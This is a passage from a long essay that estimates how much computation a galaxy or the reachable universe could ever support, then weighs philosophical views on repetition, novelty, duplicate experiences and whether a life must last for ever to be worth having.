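in units of about 1.44 bits, a factor too small to matter here. Recording more detail in a given space takes more energy, and enough energy in one place collapses into a black hole. Sandberg and Manheim use the bound to get about 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits for the Milky Way and 8.3 × 10¹²¹ for the reachable universe.

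Their larger figure for the Milky Way, 10¹³⁴ bits, comes from multiplying the most that one cubic centimetre can hold, about 10⁶⁶ bits, by the number of cubic centimetres in the galaxy. But under the formula behind that density, the limit grows with a region's surface area, not its volume. Applied to a sphere as wide as the galaxy, the formula gives only about 3 × 10¹¹¹ bits. The Bekenstein figure is lower still because it accounts for how little energy the galaxy contains for its size, and it is the better guide.

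The 1.4 × 10¹¹² possible erasures are more than half a million times the Bekenstein limit on the galaxy's memory. A civilisation can therefore have far more thoughts than it can remember at once, as long as it keeps overwriting old records. It could not reach both limits together, because energy that holds a memory cannot also be used for erasures.

### The limit for the reachable universe

A civilisation could try to gather fuel from beyond its own galaxy. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) imagined a shell of self-replicating machines that spreads outwards at almost the speed of light, converts whatever matter it meets into radiation and beams it home. Because space expands exponentially, a beam sent from more than halfway to the horizon never arrives, so the civilisation can draw on only one-eighth of the volume within the horizon. The expansion also stretches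 and weakens the radiation that does arrive. Krauss and Starkman estimated that this reduces the energy by another factor of eight on average, so that a civilisation can collect 1/64 of the energy now within the horizon. Their own formula for the stretching gives a smaller loss and a share nearer 1/22, but a factor of three makes little difference to numbers this large.

After correcting for matter, which still slows the expansion slightly, they calculated about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Dividing this energy by the Landauer limit at the horizon temperature gives at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits processed in the entire future. That is about a hundred million times the limit for one galaxy, or 4 × 10⁹⁷ brain-years under the same assumptions.

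Computers could stay where the matter is and send home only their answers, which would avoid the loss from stretched radiation. But after a certain time, signals sent by a distant computer can no longer reach home. For a computer a quarter of the way to the horizon, that time is about 15 billion years. Krauss and Starkman found that, even running at the highest speed quantum mechanics allows, such a network could process about a sixth as many bits as a central computer with unlimited time.

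These limits are lower than the horizon's entropy might suggest. Vakili's formula gives a horizon 18 billion light years away an entropy equivalent to about 5 × 10¹²² bits, though Vakili warns that nobody has shown that this entropy could be used for storage. The Bekenstein limit for the reachable universe is about sixty times Krauss and Starkman's limit on how many bits one observer can process, so no observer could fill a memory of that size even once.

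Exponential growth would reach even this limit quickly. A quantity that doubles every 18 months grows by a factor of 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ in 600 years, so Krauss and Starkman concluded that computing power cannot keep doubling at that pace for more than 600 years.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Most of these erasures would be possible only in a colder universe, which suggests that a civilisation should wait. Sandberg and colleagues proposed this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe is old and large yet shows no sign of other civilisations. Early civilisations may have secured the resources they wanted and then gone dormant until the universe cooled, which the paper calls aestivation, or sleeping through a hot season. A dormant civilisation would not experience the delay, and the same energy would allow up to 10³⁰ times as much computation once the universe was coldest.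 By their estimate, the mass-energy of the Earth alone would then allow more erasures than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe would today.

The gain from waiting stops growing once the background radiation cools to the horizon temperature. Under a cosmological constant, the universe eventually doubles in size about every 12.5 billion years, and each doubling halves the background temperature. Cooling from 2.7 kelvin to 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin takes about a hundred halvings, or 1.25 trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues give 1.4 trillion. In *The Evolution of the Cosmic Microwave Background*, Zibin, Moss and Scott (2007) estimate that the universe will be about one trillion years old at that point. By then the typical wavelength of the background radiation equals the distance to the horizon, and the horizon's thermal noise drowns the radiation out.

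Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, objected that a civilisation doesn't need to sleep first. The disorder that an erasure moves out of a memory can go into any system that is less disordered than it could be at its present energy, not just into the sky. That shortfall is the system's negentropy, and one bit of it is enough to erase one bit of memory at any temperature.

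An engine running between two identical blocks of matter, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, can power a machine that moves disorder from a memory into the cooler block. The total energy stays the same, so both blocks finish at 250 kelvin. If each has a heat capacity of one joule per kelvin, their combined entropy rises by ln(250²/(400 × 100)), or about 0.45 joules per kelvin, which is enough to erase about 4.7 × 10²² bits. This result does not depend on the temperature of the sky. The present universe is full of hot stars and cold dust, and a civilisation could use such temperature differences immediately.

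Bennett and colleagues accept that waiting would eventually pay, in a simple model and under two conditions. The civilisation must control all the matter it can reach, and that matter must have settled to a single temperature. The only remaining difference is then between the matter and the sky. If the matter has heat capacity C and temperature T_R while the sky is at T, the number of bits it can erase is

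N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

With the matter at 10 kelvin and the sky at 5 kelvin, the second bracket is about 0.31. If the civilisation waits until the sky is at 0.01 kelvin, the bracket is about 992, so waiting multiplies the number of erasures by more than 3,000. A civilisation that does not wait, and lets its matter cool along with the sky, gets the erasures corresponding to 0.31 and almost none afterwards.

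The objection removes the reason to sleep through the present era, but it doesn't make the full 10¹¹² erasures available now. If a civilisation turned the galaxy's whole mass into radiation and sealed it in a box as wide as the galaxy, the radiation would settle at about 950 kelvin and hold roughly 4 × 10⁷⁹ bits of disorder. A black hole of the same mass would hold about 3 × 10¹⁰¹. Any further disorder has to leave as heat, which takes less energy per bit when the sky is colder. A civilisation can therefore think now without reducing the number of erasures it can make later, so long as it keeps its waste heat in matter it controls, but most of the 10¹¹² erasures still have to wait for the cold era. Bennett and colleagues doubt that a more realistic model would show even this late gain, since a thinning background absorbs heat ever more slowly and no insulation is perfect.

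*Slysh haloes* (2026), a study of how astronomers might detect cold computers by their waste heat, says the case for waiting is disputed and describes a separate trade-off between speed and total computation. Small, hot machines compute fastest for their mass, while cold ones get the most computation out of their energy. A civilisation in a hurry, perhaps because it has rivals, might reasonably choose to run hot machines and use its energy early.

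### How long the spending takes

Cold machines are slow because they lose heat slowly. A body radiates heat in proportion to its surface area and the fourth power of its temperature, so a machine running at a tenth of the temperature must use energy 10,000 times more slowly. Sandberg and colleagues calculated the effect on a civilisation that uses the ordinary matter of a supercluster and has a radiator 326 million light years across.

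| Working temperature | Power | Time until the energy runs out | Erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ K | 6 × 10²¹ W | 10³³ years | 10⁹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W | 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ |
| about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10⁻⁷⁵ W | more than 10¹²⁹ years | 10¹¹⁵ |

Their paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures for the warmest case, but their formula yields 10⁹⁰. They regard 10⁻⁸ kelvin as more realistic than the coldest case, because below about that temperature memory errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling does little to prevent. In the coldest case, the civilisation would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from each erased bit. That estimate is optimistic, because a body radiates poorly at wavelengths much longer than itself.

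The decay of matter could therefore drastically reduce the amount of thought possible. Suppose protons last 10³⁴ years and the Milky Way's civilisation has a radiator as wide as the galaxy. To use 2.7 × 10⁵⁹ joules before the protons decay, it must run at about 5 × 10⁻⁵ kelvin, which allows about 6 × 10⁸⁶ erasures, or 2 × 10⁶⁴ brain-years. If protons lasted 10,000 times longer, it could perform ten times as many erasures.

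If matter does last, a civilisation whose subjective time follows its rate of computing would not notice how slowly it was running. But more time does not give it more energy, and its surroundings stop getting colder after the first trillion years or so. After that, a longer future helps only by letting the civilisation run more slowly, and so closer to the lowest temperature. This can bring it nearer to the galaxy's limit of 1.4 × 10¹¹² erasures, but it could not exceed that limit even with endless time.

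## Would endless existence bring new experience or only repetition?

Endless time does not guarantee a mind new thoughts, because a mind that runs for ever must eventually repeat itself if its memory stays the same size.

### Why a finite memory must repeat

A mind with N bits of memory, counting everything inside it that affects what it does next, has 2ᴺ possible states. Suppose it follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside.

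1. Let it run for 2ᴺ steps. Including the starting state, it has now passed through 2ᴺ + 1 states. Only 2ᴺ different states exist, so at least one of them has occurred twice.
2. Say that the same state occurred at step i and again at step j. The present state fixes the next one, so the state at step j + 1 matches the state at i + 1, the state at j + 2 matches the state at i + 2, and so on.
3. From step i onwards, the mind goes round the same loop of j − i steps for ever.

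Most machines would start repeating long before this limit. A ten-bit machine has 1,024 states, but with randomly chosen rules it would return to an earlier state after about 40 steps on average. Reversible machines run longer on average before repeating, because each state has only one predecessor and so the machine can't enter a loop from outside it. A ten-bit reversible machine with random rules would take about 512 steps on average to return to its starting state.

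The same reasoning gives the smallest memory that avoids repetition. To pass through t different states, a mind needs at least log₂ t bits. A trillion steps need 40 bits, and the galaxy's whole budget of about 10¹¹² steps needs 373, about as many as a computer uses to store 47 characters of text. An endless life without repetition needs a memory that grows without limit, but it can grow extremely slowly, because each extra bit doubles the time available. Dyson's analogue memory would grow at this rate.

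Avoiding exact repetition is therefore easy, but it does little to guarantee new experience. A mind could relive the same day for ever while a counter in its memory went up by one each morning. The mind would never be in the same state twice, and the counter would need only one more bit each time the number of days doubled.

Random events or outside signals can break a mind out of its loop, but they do not give it more states. It could visit its 2ᴺ states in an order that never settles into a cycle, just as the decimal expansion of √2 never does despite using only ten digits. There are still only finitely many possible sequences of states of any given length, so an endless life with a fixed memory must repeat some day, and even some whole century, infinitely many times.

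Friedrich Nietzsche applied similar reasoning to the whole universe in his notebooks of the 1880s. He argued that a finite amount of force has only finitely many arrangements, so in infinite time every arrangement must return. The sociologist Georg Simmel objected that a finite number of parts can have infinitely many positions. He imagined three wheels on one axle, each with a mark on its rim, with the marks lined up at the start. The second wheel turns twice as fast as the first, and the third turns at 1/π times the first's speed. Because π is irrational, the three marks never line up again. Henri Poincaré had already proved a weaker result in 1890. An isolated mechanical system with limited space and energy will, from almost any starting arrangement, return arbitrarily close to it. Whether an endless universe repeats exactly or only approximately depends on whether its states are discrete,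 like the settings of a switch, or continuous, like the angle of a wheel.

### More lives than any budget could sample

A finite future has the opposite problem, with far more possible experiences than energy to have them. Suppose that a life contains one meaningful bit a second, a yes-or-no difference that matters to the person living it. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so such a life could go in 2^(2.5 × 10⁹) different ways, or about 10^(7.6 × 10⁸), a number with about 760 million digits.

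If each life takes 10¹⁵ steps a second, the galaxy's energy could support about 5 × 10⁸⁷ lives of 80 years. At one bit a second, less than five minutes of life has that many possible versions. A civilisation that gave every person a different life would therefore run out of energy after trying almost none of the possible lives.

One meaningful bit a second may be too high an estimate, but the conclusion holds at much lower rates. With one meaningful yes-or-no difference a month, an 80-year life still has about 10²⁸⁹ possible versions. The galaxy could exhaust the possibilities only if each life contained fewer than about 292 such differences, or one every hundred days.

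Even 10^(7.6 × 10⁸) possible lives is a finite number, so an endless succession of 80-year lives would eventually repeat some of them. To keep producing new ones, an endless civilisation, unlike a finite one, would have to make lives longer or minds larger without limit.

### Different experiences and interesting ones

These counts treat every difference as equal, but many differences don't make an experience worth having. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, asked in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) whether people with unlimited time would run out of fun. In his food example, a cook can combine a few basic tastes into an enormous number of meals, but someone with unlimited time would eventually exhaust them, and a new sense no more complex than taste would become boring just as fast. He proposed that people could keep having fun through emotional involvement in an ever-expanding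 supply of new and complex problems, each containing many layers of smaller problems.

On this account, novelty depends on the level at which we look. Yudkowsky imagines a woman named Carol who carries out by hand every elementary step of a program that amounts to a superintelligent mind enjoying itself. Carol would be bored almost at once because the steps are all alike, but the mind made up of those steps might be solving a problem nobody had solved before.

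Yudkowsky also asked whether a linear gain in fun needs exponentially more computation. The answer would greatly affect how much fun a finite future could contain. If each extra unit of fun took twice as much computation as the one before, the galaxy's 1.4 × 10¹¹² steps would be enough for about 372 units. The limit for the reachable universe is a hundred million times larger, but it would allow only 27 more. If every unit took the same amount of computation, the larger limit would allow a hundred million times as much fun.

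Yudkowsky thought that experience so far pointed the other way. Humans quickly tire of problems that would occupy an ape for years, but they can enjoy a far larger range of problems that apes can't understand. He inferred that the space of fun grows exponentially as intelligence grows linearly, but admitted that he had no mathematical theory to prove it. The inference rests on a single comparison between two kinds of brain, so we can't know from it how the relation would change for minds a billion times larger.

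Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Complex Novelty* (2008), which opens with a character from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, a human mind running on a computer, has altered himself to love woodwork and has carved 162,329 table legs. Earlier he had proved new theorems in group theory, written more than three hundred comic operas and studied the brain for 67 years. Yudkowsky found the passage horrifying. Peer learned nothing new from the last table leg, and Yudkowsky argued that a mind that changes so little hardly experiences time.

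Peer's case is weaker evidence that novelty runs out than it looks. In the novel, a program he set up assigns him new interests at random intervals, and one reader of *Complex Novelty* pointed out that his move from operas to table legs may have been chance. The passage shows that a mind can stop wanting novelty while plenty of it remains.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that learning is fun but uses up fun. Someone who solves a first Rubik's Cube learns general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that rearranges a few pieces and leaves the rest almost undisturbed, and so has less to learn from a larger cube. But those ideas also bring harder problems within reach, so as a mind improves, the problems that are neither trivial nor impossible for it become harder. He argues that even if the number of enjoyable problems grew only as N² for a mind of size N, while the number of problems it could represent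 grew as 2ᴺ, there would still be more fun than anyone could handle.

That is true for one person but not for a civilisation. If N is the number of bits in a human cortex, about 8 × 10¹⁵, then there are N², or about 6 × 10³¹, problems to solve. One person solving a problem a day would need more than 10²⁹ years to finish them. Ten billion people dividing them up would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ years, and the galaxy's energy could keep those people thinking for 4 × 10⁷⁹ years. Another reader of the post worried that if people could copy insights directly from one brain to another, nobody could have the fun of making a discovery unless it was new to everybody.

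Larger minds would remove the shortage. A single mind that used all 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits of the galaxy's maximum memory would have about 6 × 10²¹² such problems, far more than it has steps in which to solve them. On Yudkowsky's assumptions, a finite future therefore runs out of interesting problems only if its minds stop growing.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, tried to define the space of fun more exactly. They treat fun as a function of a mind and a piece of information. It is true if the mind can turn the information into knowledge and meets one of two further conditions:

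- Novelty fun requires that the mind has never learned this particular thing before. A biologist who finds a new beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun.
- Process fun requires only that the mind enjoys the processing, whether or not the information is new. Someone who returns to a favourite painting in a different mood has process fun.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy could not prove that the function is true infinitely often, either for all possible minds together or for any human mind. The repetition proof partly answers this question. A mind with a fixed memory might receive new information for ever, but it would have to forget old information to make room. So its endless enjoyment would come from returning to familiar things, or from rediscovering them after forgetting them, as people do with old films.

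### Do the important discoveries run out first?

An endless supply of new problems might still be disappointing if the best ones came first. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which technology has removed the need for human effort. He also asks whether astronomical populations would exhaust the opportunities to be interesting, according to Bayesian Investor's review (2024). Another review, by steve.blog (2024), quotes Bostrom's forecast that objective interestingness will probably peak around the arrival of machine superintelligence. It might stay very high for about a decade and then fall below its level in even stagnant periods of history, because people or machines would already have found the most important things.

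How much this matters depends on how fast importance declines. Suppose the first discovery is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on. An endless series of discoveries would then be worth only 2 in total, and the first ten would supply 99.9 per cent of it. If the values were instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total would grow without limit, but so slowly that 10¹¹² discoveries would add up to only about 258. The value of each new discovery shrinks towards zero in both cases, but an endless future contains infinitely more value than a finite one only in the second. Nobody knows which pattern real discoveries follow, if either.

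The reviewer at steve.blog argues that the forecast is wrong because every idea recombines earlier ones, so the number of possible ideas grows exponentially. A hundred ideas have 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ combinations of any size. But most combinations of good ideas are worthless, just as most combinations of good ingredients don't make a meal.

Yudkowsky's argument from mathematics addresses depth more directly. A Turing machine is a theoretical computer that follows a fixed table of rules, and the Busy Beaver number for N is the most steps that a machine with N states can take before stopping, if it starts with a blank tape. The values for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The value for five, 47,176,870, was a conjecture when Yudkowsky wrote, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024. No single program can compute the whole sequence, because such a program could be used to tell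 whether any given machine ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that. Yudkowsky took the sequence as a sign that there are endlessly many insights that nobody could derive from earlier ones. He called the argument suggestive, not conclusive, and conceded that studying ever larger Turing machines might not seem like an adventure to anyone. The argument establishes an endless supply of new truths but doesn't show whether they are important.

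The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that progress can be unlimited. In his account, knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise them, and every good explanation exposes problems that nobody could have stated before. He concludes that problems are inevitable but that people can solve them, since people can achieve anything the laws of physics permit if they have the right knowledge. On this view there is no fixed stock of discoveries to use up, because earlier discoveries raise the questions that later ones answer.

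Deutsch has some historical support. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the grand principles of physics were probably already in place, and that future discoveries would be found in the sixth decimal place. Quantum theory and relativity followed within eleven years. Any list of the deep discoveries made so far will be finite, and we can't infer from its length how many remain. But the same history is compatible with a finite number of deep laws, of which physicists in 1894 had found only some.

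Deutsch holds that human minds are universal, so with enough time and memory they could understand anything that can be understood. Yudkowsky thinks some insights need a larger and better-designed brain. On either view, unlimited understanding requires unlimited memory, which a universe with a cosmological constant doesn't provide. Deutsch suggested that a civilisation might collect dark energy and use it to keep thinking for ever, more and more slowly. If dark energy is a true constant, the fixed temperature of the cosmological horizon rules this out. Knowledge in such a universe would have a limit, although energy might run out long before there was nothing left to discover.

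Bostrom also considers values that do not depend on discovery. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes a passage in which the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. Fulfilment might also be satiable, meaning that a person can have enough of it, in a way that interestingness is not. According to the same review, Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived a billion years would run out of possible art. He suggests that such a person could adjust their standards to notice ever finer differences. To anyone who thinks that interest is objective, this adjustment will seem much like Peer's decision to love table legs.

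Bostrom compares a civilisation that has stopped developing to a "living kaleidoscope", with fixed rules and limits but an inexhaustible variety of patterns. In a finite future, the variety could be inexhaustible in practice, since a kaleidoscope with only 400 bits has more possible patterns than the galaxy has steps in which to produce them. In an endless future with a fixed memory, the patterns must eventually repeat.

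### Does a second run add anything?

A mind in a perfect loop can never notice the repetition, because it would have to remember an earlier lap, and its memory at each point is the same on every lap. The thousandth lap feels the same as the first, so the repetition cannot bore it. Nietzsche turned the idea into a test of attitude in *The Gay Science* (1882), where a demon announces that you will live your present life again innumerable times, with nothing new in it. Whether this would add vastly to your life or add nothing depends on whether we count identical experiences separately.

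Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, named two views about what happens when two brains are in exactly the same state and go through exactly the same changes. On Duplication, there are two experiences that are exactly alike, while on Unification there is one experience with two physical bases. Unification applies across time as well as space, so a later copy of a state that occurred a million years ago would add no new experience.

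Bostrom defends Duplication with four main arguments:

- If someone copies a brain that is in severe pain, Unification implies that the copy adds no pain. It seems absurd that torture could be harmless because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere.
- The universe may be infinite, and random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere. On Unification, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would exist already.
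- In such a universe, a few deluded observers would measure the background radiation at 3.1 kelvin while vastly more measured it correctly at 2.7. On Duplication, the majority gives us reason to trust our own reading. On Unification, each exact experience counts once, so the majority disappears.
- On Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10.32 tonight, when it first enters a state that has occurred nowhere else, and stop two minutes later, although nothing about your brain would seem unusual.

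Bruno, a contributor to an online discussion, called the second argument "wishful thinking", and the argument does base a claim about what exists on an unwelcome conclusion. The objection has less force against the argument from measurements, because if we had no way to trust measurements, we would have no reason to believe in an infinite universe. Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification in the literature, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In Zuboff's thought experiment, surgeons swap two identical brains piece by piece until each lies where the other was. If you are one of the brains, there is no point at which you move across the room, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that the case may raise a puzzle about who you are, but that two streams of experience could exist throughout.

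The total view adds up value, so one pass through a loop of 1,000 happy years, each worth 1, is worth 1,000. If Duplication is right, ten passes are worth 10,000 and an endless loop is infinitely good. But an endless loop of one pleasant minute would then also be infinitely good, and so better than any finite future, however rich. If Unification is right, the endless 1,000-year loop is worth 1,000, the same as a single pass, and a varied future that ended after 1,001 equally happy years would be better.

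A mind with a fixed memory has only finitely many different experiences of any given length. If experiences also have some maximum length, Unification and the repetition proof together imply that an endless future of such minds contains a finite amount of experience, all of which could in principle fit in a finite future. Endlessness would then add value only if memory kept growing. In an infinite universe of the kind Bostrom describes, however, even the first run through these experiences would add nothing, so anyone who uses Unification to dismiss endless loops has to explain why it does not also make finite futures worthless.

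The argument from pain also applies to loops. Suppose someone will be in agony for an hour, and a machine will then restore their brain and surroundings to how they were at the start and run the hour again. Most people would think the second hour worth preventing. If it is, a second hour of joy seems worth having, unless repetition affects the value of good and bad experiences differently.

Bostrom adds that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. He considers a computer with unreliable parts that, by luck, still completes the right sequence of steps. As the parts become less reliable, the computer gradually changes from running a mind to producing random noise, and Bostrom finds it implausible that experience would vanish at some exact point. He suggests that such a run might contain, for example, 0.85 of an experience, which would feel no different from a whole one. If an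 ageing machine looped forever and each lap contained half as much experience as the one before, the total would be only twice the amount in the first lap, even on Duplication.

### Copies that count for less

Many people find both answers too extreme. The post *Population ethics and the value of variety* holds that ten different people are more valuable than ten who are exactly alike, even if all of them are equally happy. Someone could hold this view and still accept Duplication, by agreeing that ten identical experiences exist but denying that they are worth ten times as much as one.

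Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, turns this idea into a formal theory. It arranges possible types of experience in a landscape, with similar types close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area around it. Further near-copies add less and less light, and no area can exceed a maximum brightness. In this theory, the value of a world is the total brightness of its good experiences, minus a similar total for bad ones.

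In the draft's simplest version, an area that receives an amount x of welfare has the value x/(x + 1). If we ignore the effect on neighbouring areas, one experience with welfare 1 is worth 1/2, two copies are worth 2/3 and three are worth 3/4. However often the experience recurs, the total value never exceeds 1. Ten different experiences with welfare 1, each occurring once, are worth 5 in total.

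The draft's own example has nine areas and includes neighbours. Endless copies of one type of life are worth at most 6 in this example, because they add intensity to no more than six areas. A finite population varied enough to bring every area to an intensity of 3 is worth 9 × 3/4, or 6.75. A finite future can therefore be better than endless repetition, although nobody in it is happier.

MacAskill doesn't think copies lose value as fast as in this example. In the version he prefers, copies count almost in full until their number becomes very large, so a second pass through a happy life would be nearly as good as the first. In a follow-up post of the same name, he contrasts this view with Unification, on which an exact copy adds no value, while a copy with a slightly different background colour counts in full. If the mind that relives one day is aware of its running counter, each day has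 its full value under Unification. On the Saturation View, the days are still near-copies, and their total value has a ceiling.

| Future | Duplication | Unification | Saturation View |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through 1,000 happy years | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| The same years repeated for ever | infinite | 1,000 | much more than one pass, up to a ceiling |
| The same years for ever, with a trivial new detail each time | infinite | infinite | about the same ceiling |
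| A million varied happy years, then an end | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |

On the Saturation View, whether the million varied years are better than the endless loop depends on how high the ceiling is, and the draft gives no figure for it.

MacAskill's main argument for valuing variety concerns a single life. Suppose you could live for an extremely long time without ever being bored, either reliving your best possible moment or having many different wonderful experiences. He expects most people to choose variety, and thinks the same preference should carry over from one life to a whole world. The draft also compares experiences with achievements and works of art. Michelangelo's *David* had more value than any of its replicas, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth.

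Some critics reject the premise that variety is good in itself. A response called *The Reified Referent* suggests that variety could instead be useful, for instance because it encourages exploration. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from a world of identical best lives to a varied one makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies with the analogy of a single life, which variety can make better as a whole even though some of its moments fall short of the best possible experience.

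Suffering is a harder problem for the view, as the draft acknowledges. If repeated pain also counts for less and less, then once a world contains enough suffering of one kind, adding more makes it hardly any worse. An endless loop of torture would be only slightly worse than a sufficiently long one. MacAskill considers letting bad experiences add up in full while capping the total value of good ones, but then enough suffering would outweigh any possible amount of good.

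## Must a life or a civilisation last for ever to be worth having?

Some writers have thought that an existence that ends is ultimately worth nothing, however much it contains. If they are right, a galaxy's worth of varied experience that eventually ends is no better than a wasted afternoon. Others have thought that an endless existence would be unbearable, or would have no room for the things people value.

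### The case that an ending empties what came before

Leo Tolstoy was nearly fifty, healthy, happily married and famous when he began to ask what his work would lead to. In *A Confession* he recalls thinking about his estate and suddenly asking himself what would follow if he had 6,000 desyatinas of land (about 16,000 acres) and 300 horses, "and what then?" He could ask the same question about becoming more famous than Shakespeare. He and everyone he loved would die, and sooner or later people would forget his work. He compared himself to a traveller in an Eastern fable who climbs into a dry well to escape a wild beast and sees a dragon waiting at the bottom. The traveller clings to a twig while two mice, one black and one white, gnaw through it, and he licks some drops of honey from the leaves. The dragon is death, and the mice are night and day. The honey stood for Tolstoy's family and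 his writing, which he could no longer enjoy once he had recognised that death was coming.

The fable describes a man who can no longer enjoy good things, but it does not show that they were never good. Living for ever would not settle Tolstoy's question either, since an immortal landowner could still ask "and what then?" Tolstoy partly saw this himself. He had once taken comfort in the idea that everything in infinite space and time develops towards perfection, but he decided that the words meant nothing, because the infinite has no forward or backward.

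William James considered the end of the whole universe in *Lecture III* of *Pragmatism* (1907). He argued that if the world stopped this instant, it would make no difference whether God or blind matter had produced it, because its contents would be the same either way, "a gift which can't be taken back". But he thought the difference was enormous for a world that still has a future. The science of his day predicted that the sun would fade and everything matter had built would dissolve, leaving no memory or influence behind. In James's view, a God would remember the old ideals and bring them to fruition elsewhere, even if this world burned or froze. He called the need for "an eternal moral order" one of the deepest that people have.

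James's own thought experiment limits what follows from this. If a finished world keeps the good it contained, a later collapse can't cancel that good. People have less to hope for without his eternal order, and they may feel that keenly, but they lose further good rather than the good they already had. James also wanted ideals to survive, and they might survive in a God's memory after the last human being had died.

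The philosopher and theologian William Lane Craig goes further in *The Absurdity of Life Without God*, an essay on the Christian website bethinking. He grants that a life can matter by influencing other events, but calls this relative significance. He argues that a life has ultimate significance only if some of those events matter ultimately, and that none do if every person, the human race and the universe all come to nothing. On his view, doctors relieve pain and diplomats secure peace, but the universe ends up the same whatever they do, and it would have made no ultimate difference if the Big Bang had never happened.

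Craig thinks a life needs both immortality and God to have ultimate meaning. To show that endless time isn't enough, he recalls a science-fiction story about an astronaut alone on a barren rock with two vials, one of poison and one of a potion for immortality. The astronaut means to drink the poison but drinks the potion by mistake, and faces a pointless existence that will never end.

### Does Nagel answer the demand for permanence?

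In "The Absurd" (1971), the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked whether an absurd life of seventy years would not be infinitely absurd if it lasted for ever. He also argued that if our present acts are too remote to matter in a million years, then whatever happens then is too remote to matter now, and so is the fact that our acts will have stopped mattering. A reader put both arguments to Craig in *Is Life Absurd without God?* (2010), an exchange on Craig's website, Reasonable Faith.

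Craig rightly replied that the argument about an eternal life confuses a necessary condition with a sufficient one. Oxygen won't make a stone burn, but a fire still needs it. Nagel shows that endless time could not by itself stop a life from being absurd, as Craig's astronaut also illustrates. This leaves open whether a life that ends can be meaningful.

Nagel's argument about a million years is more damaging. Craig objects that causes run forwards in time, so an event in the distant future makes no difference to the present. But Nagel was asking about importance, so Craig still has to explain why we should judge a happy day by how things stand when nobody is alive.

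Nagel's best answer to the demand for permanence, in the same paper, is that some acts need no further purpose, such as taking aspirin for a headache or stopping a child from touching a hot stove. Sparing the child a burn is worthwhile even if the child, the house and the planet are all gone in ten billion years. If every act had to be justified by a later result, that result would need justifying too, and an endless future would only add more results to justify.

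Craig agrees that the chain must stop somewhere, and says that it stops with God, who is good enough to need no further justification. But once something can be good in itself, the argument no longer depends on duration, and Craig needs another reason to deny that sparing a child pain is good in itself. His reason is that without God there are no objective moral values, which he also uses to dismiss the suggestion that the outcome of the Second World War mattered because good triumphed over evil. This is a claim about where values come from, and if true, it would apply equally to a godless universe that lasted for ever.

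Other critics attack Craig's claim that God would supply what a finite life lacks. *Fairness and Futility* argues that if God guarantees ultimate justice, human acts play no part in bringing it about. It concludes that life is futile if God does exist, on a definition of futility close to Craig's own. Nagel observed that people can step back from any purpose, however grand, and ask why it matters. *On God and Our Ultimate Purpose* develops this idea to argue that the concept of an ultimate purpose is incoherent.

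Some achievements have to last to succeed. If villagers build a dam to protect their valley for ever and it fails after a thousand years, they have not done what they set out to do. But the dam kept the houses of about forty generations dry, and its collapse doesn't cancel that benefit.

### Williams on the tedium of immortality

Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that endless life would itself be a misfortune. "The Makropulos Case" takes its name from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman, Elina Makropulos, who takes an elixir at 42 and lives for another 300 years without growing older. By then she is bored with everything, stops taking the elixir and dies. Preston Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, sets out the reasoning that Williams built on her story:

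1. Some desires depend on being alive anyway. You want a dentist to mend your tooth if you are going to go on living, but you don't live in order to have it mended. Other desires, such as wanting to finish a book, give you a reason to go on living. Williams called these categorical desires.
2. A longer life is worth wanting only if the person who lives it is still you, which for Williams requires a constant character, and only if that life serves the aims you have now.
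3. Having a character means being drawn to some experiences and not others, so only a finite range of experiences suits any one character.
4. Given enough time, a person whose character stays the same will go through the whole range. Their categorical desires then die, and they end up like Elina.
5. If they live a series of separate lives instead, with no memory of the earlier ones, they might escape boredom. But those later lives have no connection to the aims they have now, so they have no reason to want them.

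Several philosophers have denied that a finite range of experiences must end in boredom. John Martin Fischer distinguished pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove that they can has no reason to climb it again, but people who love music, good meals or prayer can keep returning to them if enough time passes in between.

Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa distinguished two kinds of boredom. Situational boredom comes from particular circumstances, such as a dull lecture, and passes when they change. Habitual boredom is a lasting failure to take an interest in anything. An immortal could put up with any amount of situational boredom, so Williams's argument depends on the habitual kind. Bortolotti and Nagasawa argued that he had given no persuasive reason to think an endless life must produce it.

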